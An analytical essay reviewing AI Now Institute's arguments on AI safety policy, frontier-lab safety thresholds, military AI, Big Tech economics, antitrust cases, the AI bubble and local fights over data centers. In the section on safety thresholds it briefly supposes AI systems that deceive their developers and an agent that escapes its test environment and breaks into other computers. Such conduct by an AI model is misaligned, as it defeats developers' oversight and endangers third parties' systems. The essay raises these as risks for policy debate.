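California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. The state could sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or similar harm. The bill's co-sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organized the extinction statement.

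OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic declined to support it at first, then said after amendments that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it covered large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Khlaaf makes a similar point about context but draws stricter conclusions from it.

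Brennan and colleagues treat this as proof of the companies' bad faith. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", and 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against what Brennan and colleagues call a minor safety provision. They are right about OpenAI. But the episode weakens their wider claim, because the people most worried about extinction were asking for a binding law that most of the leading companies did not want. If a company warns about AI's dangers only until a bill is proposed, that is a reason to distrust the company, but not everyone else who gives the same warning.

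The bill doesn't fit a simple division between the two camps either. Another co-sponsor was the California arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The group contributed to the shadow report, and two of its staff contributed to *Artificial Power*.

### The arms race with China

If AI could become a superweapon, the US has a reason to keep it from China. Brennan and colleagues think that warnings about existential risk have encouraged this reasoning and helped to justify ever stricter controls on chip exports. In one clear example, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, co-wrote an article in January 2025 on how Trump could keep America's AI advantage.

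The claim is weak as a general explanation of the arms race. Brennan and colleagues themselves say that companies have used the race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s, well before extinction became a mainstream subject. In his opening remarks at the Senate's forum on national security, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. Most of the 21 guests came from the technology and defense industries, and only two civil society groups and one union attended. Export controls also hurt some of the industry, including Nvidia, which has lobbied against them.

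Russell and Bengio were leading signatories of a March 2023 letter that asked every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months rather than race to build them. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, wants to win the AI race. He said in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not decide the future of AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Vance could mock safety only because AI researchers had detached the word from its engineering meaning, which covers the reliable power plants he praised in the same speech. I doubt a different vocabulary would have changed his mind, since politicians also attack safety rules in industries where nobody talks about extinction.

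Their more useful point is that if the US military rushes to adopt unreliable models to stay ahead of China, it gives its opponents new systems to attack. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

AI Now's critique is strongest on the thresholds in the frontier labs' safety policies, the points at which a lab says a model needs stronger safeguards or is too dangerous to release. Khlaaf and Myers West compare these thresholds with the practice of older industries, starting with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis.

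Starr distinguished between estimating how likely a technology is to hurt people, which experts do, and deciding how much of that risk to accept, which society does. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Once a limit is set, engineers can design systems to meet it. In the most demanding class of safety system that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

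A company then writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets the limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West find three things missing from the labs' versions:

- Public agreement. The labs choose their own thresholds, so the experts who estimate the risk also decide how much of it everyone else must accept.
- Numbers. Anthropic's policy spoke of models not causing "large-scale catastrophe", with no probability attached and no definition of catastrophe.
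- A specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft under particular rules, while labs test a general model on general tasks and hope that the results carry over.

They also say that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a target, when the target should come first. The complaint about public agreement seems unanswerable to me. A private company has an obvious conflict of interest when it decides how much danger to impose on other people, however sincere its staff.

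The demand for numbers is harder to meet. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of many valves, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that might deceive their developers. The history of nuclear power is also less reassuring than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The first full-scale commercial reactor in the US started up in 1957, but the federal regulator did not settle its numerical safety goals until 1986. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on thresholds for AI could take decades, but labs need some rule for the models they are releasing now, and a vague one may be better than none.

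Testing each use separately works for a model that reads X-rays, but it doesn't cover what an agent might do outside its assigned task, which worries many safety researchers. Khlaaf and Myers West call such fears speculative and say that "alignment" research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, confuses a system's safety with its purpose. Yet they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in hazardous ways. By that definition, an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into other computers is unsafe, whether or not AI could cause human extinction.

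### What the focus on catastrophic weapons leaves out

AI Now had already argued that labs and governments worry about the wrong military dangers. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected to the focus on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wanted more attention to armies' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

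Their main example was Israel's use of the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to select and track targets in Gaza. These systems show what can happen when an army relies on error-prone predictions from personal data, although, as Khlaaf and colleagues say, they are not foundation models. Developers also train commercial foundation models on personal data, and attackers can sometimes extract it by prompting the model. An adversary could therefore use a commercial chatbot to obtain personal data for surveillance or targeting.

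The usual policies do little about this. Biden's executive order applied reporting rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that almost no model had reached, so it didn't cover the models that militaries were using. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop people from extracting data through its public interface. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that developers may have to remove personal data from training sets, and that militaries may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

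Part of this argument soon found support when the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel was using commercial American models in war. In comments collected by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called the report the first confirmation of its kind. The paper's account of how personal data could get from a chatbot to a target list is less convincing, because a government can buy such data from a broker more easily than it can extract fragments from a model.

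Khlaaf and colleagues were also too quick to call the danger from weapons of mass destruction hypothetical. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. This was the company's own cautious judgment, but that is a poor reason to ignore biological risks. Governments should examine both those risks and the labs' military customers, which the labs' policies cover much less.

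### Common ground

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, AI Now signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They called for laws requiring independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use, and said that companies should not "mark their own homework".

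AI Now and safety researchers also hold similar views on the burden of proof, which AI Now has wanted to put on companies since 2023. Some participants at the summit suggested that governments might in some cases presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. AI Now would apply the principle to hiring tools as well as frontier models, while a safety researcher may care mainly about frontier models.

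In 2025 both sides fought federal preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws. Encode and other groups worried about extreme risks opposed the ten-year ban that Kak had testified against. So did Amodei, which again shows that the labs don't all want the same policies. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Three weeks later the White House published an AI plan that proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, which West said "amounts to a workaround". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

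AI Now and the extreme-risk groups mostly worked in parallel. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute is among the contributors to *Artificial Power*, but if AI Now and these groups ran a joint campaign in 2025 or 2026, neither has publicized it much. Papers that accuse "AI safety" organizations of helping to subvert democracy probably make cooperation harder.

AI Now also disagrees about competition with many of the people who fear extinction. It wants to break up the power of the largest companies. They think competition pushes labs to cut corners, and would rather have a few labs that governments can watch closely. Both sides would be satisfied with a law on independent testing, but might not be with a law that split up Google.

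## "Artificial Power" (2025) and how its claims have held up

*Artificial Power*, which AI Now published on June 3, 2025, is angrier than *Confronting Tech Power*. Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote it early in Donald Trump's second term, while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting federal agencies and promising that AI could do some of their work. They repeated the argument that AI depends on Big Tech, and added that the AI boom was a bubble and that the largest companies had arranged for other people to bear much of the loss if it burst.

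A year and a half later, the report looks strongest on who pays for data centers and weakest on what AI can do.

### Why Big Tech wins either way

The argument starts with the cost of running chatbots on cloud servers. If compute stays scarce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can charge a lot for it. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less, but Brennan and colleagues expect people to use so much more AI that total demand for compute grows anyway. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. If the price of an answer halves, though, the cloud companies' revenue rises only if customers ask for more than twice as many answers.

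Big Tech also owns many of the products that use AI, so cheaper models help Meta make more ads and Microsoft add AI to its office software. Brennan and colleagues point to the day in January 2025 when DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, while Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. They don't mention that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also fell that day. Those are two of the three big cloud companies, so the market's first reaction to cheap AI fits the theory less well than they suggest.

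If demand for AI collapsed, cloud companies could use some data centers for ordinary computing and cancel leases on others. Utilities would have a harder time adjusting because they build power plants and lines that last for decades, while their contracts with large customers guarantee minimum payments for only two years on average. When a data center closes early, households may have to cover the cost. Utilities also give Big Tech confidential discounts and may raise other customers' rates to make up the difference.

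"Artificial Power" attributes a 37 percent rise in Georgia's household bills to data centers. This overstates the data centers' effect, because customers were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had gone billions of dollars over budget.

An argument that picks the same winner whether compute is scarce or cheap needs some way to fail. Brennan and colleagues don't propose a test, but several follow from what they wrote:

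- Total spending on compute could fall as models get cheaper.
- Customers could move AI work to their own machines or to smaller clouds. The report cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies will host 60 to 65 percent of AI workloads by 2030, so a much lower share would count against it.
- State regulators could make data centers pay the full cost of the power equipment built for them.
- In a crash, Big Tech's shareholders could lose far more than taxpayers and utility customers.

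Spending has not fallen so far. West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told senators on June 11 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. But this spending reflects what the companies expect to earn, and those expectations may be wrong.

The spending also makes a crash more dangerous for Big Tech. In 2025 AI Now said that these companies were wealthy enough to withstand losses. By 2026 West was saying that they had issued $121 billion in new debt in a single year. A company that borrows to build doesn't come out ahead if the investment fails. The evidence supports the weaker claim that Big Tech would lose heavily in a crash but could pass part of the loss to others.

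### What Indiana gives up

Tax breaks are one way the public shares the cost. A 2019 Indiana law exempts data centers from the state's 7 percent sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data center would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity, so the state would forgo about $34.5 million in tax a year, or $1.72 billion over 50 years.

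For one data center, that is about $5 a year for each of Indiana's roughly 6.9 million residents. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle could use twice as much power.

The calculation assumes that the data center's power bill stays the same for half a century and treats a dollar in the 2070s as equal to a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the lost revenue is worth about $630 million today. But the calculation leaves out the tax on servers, which companies replace every few years.

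The exemption cost Indiana revenue only if the data center would have come without it instead of going to a state like Ohio, which is harder to establish. Brennan and colleagues give evidence for both possibilities. Meta's data center in Louisiana was reportedly a "non-starter" without a tax break, but the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites couldn't recall tax incentives ever deciding the choice. At least 32 states offer similar subsidies. Each may be acting sensibly on its own even though all of them lose revenue. That is an argument for states to limit the subsidies together, but AI Now mostly asks each state to repeal or cap its own.

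### The "zero-trust" agenda

In cybersecurity, "zero trust" means that a network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. AI Now, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech borrowed the term in 2023 for a framework based on the idea that governments should not rely on AI companies' goodwill. Its three principles were prompt enforcement of existing laws and two of AI Now's familiar demands, bright-line rules and a burden of proof on companies.

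*Artificial Power* turned these principles into a long list of proposals. Brennan and colleagues proposed banning companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages, and from using AI to deny health insurance claims. Developers of foundation models would have to publish details of their training data and submit to outside testing. A company that trained a model on illegally obtained data would have to delete the model as well as the data, a remedy the FTC has already used. Operators of nuclear plants could not use foundation models until the models passed traditional safety engineering tests.

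Some of these bright-line rules are less clear than they look. A ban on using AI to deny insurance claims applies clearly when software makes the decision, but less clearly when software flags a claim and an employee denies it with little review.

The agenda also needs a government that is willing and able to enforce it. Brennan and colleagues note that only two federal agencies were known to have staff who could investigate AI systems, and that both teams had shrunk. The report's zero-trust approach to companies relies heavily on trust in regulators, which is hard to reconcile with its accusation that the administration serves tech billionaires.

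As a partial answer, AI Now looks to states and unions. In a section on labor, Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow, describes how nurses at Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were, without needing a new law.

### Barring cloud companies from AI models

The boldest competition proposal is structural separation, which would stop one company from operating at two levels of the AI supply chain. Brennan and colleagues propose barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, so Google could not run Google Cloud and also develop its Gemini models. Big Tech companies would also have to spin off their cloud businesses, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers.

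Separation is meant to remove a conflict of interest. A cloud company that rents servers to an AI lab while selling a rival model has reason to favor its own model, and may learn things from the lab's data. AI Now also proposes rules forbidding this behavior, but a regulator would have to watch for violations. Separation is easier to police because it depends on who owns what.

Brennan and colleagues go too far in proposing to keep foundation model companies out of "other markets related to AI". Read literally, this would stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT, an application built on its own model.

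The standard economic objection to separation is that it can raise prices. If two companies with market power each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, while a company that owns both levels has reason to supply itself at cost. Google also designs chips, data centers and models to work together, which would be harder for separate firms.

AI Now wants to ban the largest cloud companies from investing in AI startups that compete with them, which might also reduce funding for AI labs. According to the report, Big Tech supplied two thirds of investment in generative AI startups in 2023. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department proposed a ban on AI investments, then dropped the proposal after Anthropic, which Google had funded, objected.

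Separation also wouldn't end dependence on Big Tech's clouds. An independent Gemini company would have to rent servers, probably from Google's old cloud business. Rules against discrimination would achieve much of what AI Now wants at less risk, if someone enforced them.

### How the Google case turned out

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. "Artificial Power" said that remedies like this "strike directly at the heart of Google's business model". AI Now hoped that the courts would make such remedies normal.

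In September 2025, Mehta let Google keep Chrome and its Android operating system but required it to share search data with competitors, according to Amnesty International's summary of the ruling. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026), however, described "only modest limits" on Google's contracts.

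Generative AI was an important reason for the decision. Mehta wrote that it "changed the course of this case" (quoted in Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*). He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search developer had been in decades.

Brennan replied for AI Now that Google would extend its search monopoly into AI, because it could train models on trillions of search queries and promote them across dozens of its products. She was right about these advantages, though the ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini partly addressed the problem. Mehta was also relying on competition that had barely affected traditional search, where Google still had about 90 percent of the market. By contrast, Moss (2025), in *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, welcomed the decision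 as a check on the Justice Department's attempt to restructure the search market.

Google appealed the ruling in January 2026, and *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) cites "intense competition" from established companies and startups. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed. In July they asked the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

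Other antitrust cases that AI Now had hopes for also went badly. In one on online advertising, another judge declined to break up Google's ad exchange, a decision that the Open Markets Institute condemned. Brennan and colleagues had counted the FTC's case against Meta among the "major legal wins" before the judge ruled, and the FTC lost it that November.

### Whether AI is a bubble

"Artificial Power" (Brennan et al., 2025) described AI as a bubble and said that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." It noted that Anthropic had used up $5.6 billion in a year but was valued at $61.5 billion, and that OpenAI had lost $5 billion but was valued at $300 billion.

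The claim about profit was wrong even by the report's own account, since a later chapter explains how Meta can use AI to earn more from advertising at very little extra cost. AI labs' sales have also grown fast. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025.

In June West accepted that AI companies' revenues were "quickly growing", but said the companies were still subsidizing what customers paid. She also cited Uber, which spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, after which its chief operating officer said the cost was getting harder to justify. Uber's experience is evidence of strong demand as well as doubtful returns. Demand may not be growing as fast everywhere, since Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

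Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion, 28 times the valuation that AI Now had thought too high. Within a week the shares fell below their offer price, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it. A high price can't disprove a bubble, because bubbles also produce high prices. Such large swings suggest that investors have little idea what the company is worth.

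Other AI shares did worse that autumn. On October 21, Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* (2026) covered a report, not by AI Now, warning that the AI bubble was "primed to pop". Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent in a day, and chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. But the bubble, if it is one, has not burst, and on December 4 the Nasdaq was still about a quarter higher than when AI Now published *Artificial Power*.

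AI Now's warnings about debt have held up better. In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread. West had made much the same case to the Senate, citing OpenAI, which had over a trillion dollars in deals with other AI companies and chipmakers. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, its suppliers will lose money too, and many of them have deals with one another.

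West also argued that AI would harm the economy "whether or not" the bubble burst, through higher prices, lost jobs and investment diverted from other industries. This argument is more careful than the 2025 claim but harder to disprove. She said a government bailout had "arguably already begun", and the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* lists an October interview in which Kak discussed a "slow bailout".

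Most of West's examples are subsidies rather than bailouts. One was federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will power Microsoft's data centers. The four largest spenders expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, so they could manage without such aid.

On the day of West's testimony, two Democratic senators announced a bill that would have a federal office collect data on how exposed financial companies are to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The bill seems a sensible response to opaque debt, but the timing doesn't show that AI Now had any part in it.

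### What AI can do

Brennan and colleagues called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, "the argument to end all arguments". A company can use the promise of AGI to justify almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate, arguing that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. Brennan and colleagues' criticism is fair no matter how close AGI is.

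Brennan and colleagues also doubted that AGI was close. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent had said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. They dismissed tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, as measuring only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions.

The best score on that exam was 8 percent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent using tools. AI Now could reply that the questions are still closed-ended, but that objection doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent just over a year later, though it still fails on most projects.

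Brennan and colleagues also cited scholars who think that large models cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. In November 2026 AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, so there was no existing proof for it to copy. Even if this counts as remixing, it shows that remixing can do far more than the report implied.

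None of this strictly refutes the survey, because the survey was about scaling up existing methods. Labs have since changed their methods too. Forecasters still disagree about AGI. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. But AI Now used the survey to suggest that governments could treat AGI as a myth, and that advice has held up poorly.

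It was also unnecessary, since "Artificial Power" says in its opening that its case against the industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well". If a few companies control AI, the case for limiting their power gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

AI Now's later statements have mostly avoided the question. West discussed AGI in her testimony only as the industry's justification for spending. In November 2026, according to AI Now's summary of a Wired article, Heidy Khlaaf contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims". A colleague, Boyan Milanov, blamed AI's "rogue behavior" on companies that had failed to follow standard cybersecurity practice. He may well be right, but security matters more when systems are more capable.

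### Data centers on the ballot

*Artificial Power* was much better at predicting politics. Brennan and colleagues wrote that "the ground is ripe for local mobilization" against data centers. They expected higher electricity bills, water use and pollution to unite environmental and racial justice groups with rural voters, and they saw possible allies in free-market groups that dislike corporate subsidies. This was not obvious from events in state legislatures. In Virginia, only one of a group of data center bills had passed in 2025, and the governor vetoed it.

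On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers on nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water and air pollution, as AI Now had expected. Places that hold such votes already have organized opposition, so the results don't measure what the average American thinks, but they show that the issue can win votes in many parts of the country.

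AI Now predicted this campaign and has also worked on it, but did not start it. *Artificial Power* credits local groups in Indiana and Memphis that were fighting data centers before it came out. In December 2025 AI Now launched a report on using policy to stop data center expansion, and the following September it advertised for an expert on land use. At the People's AI Assembly in October 2026, Mayor Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers.

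If the movement succeeds in blocking data centers, it may protect the people who would have lived next to them, but it could also have the unwanted effect of shielding Amazon, Microsoft and Google from new competitors. By AI Now's own reasoning, companies that already own data centers can charge more when compute is scarce, and a moratorium on new ones makes it scarcer.
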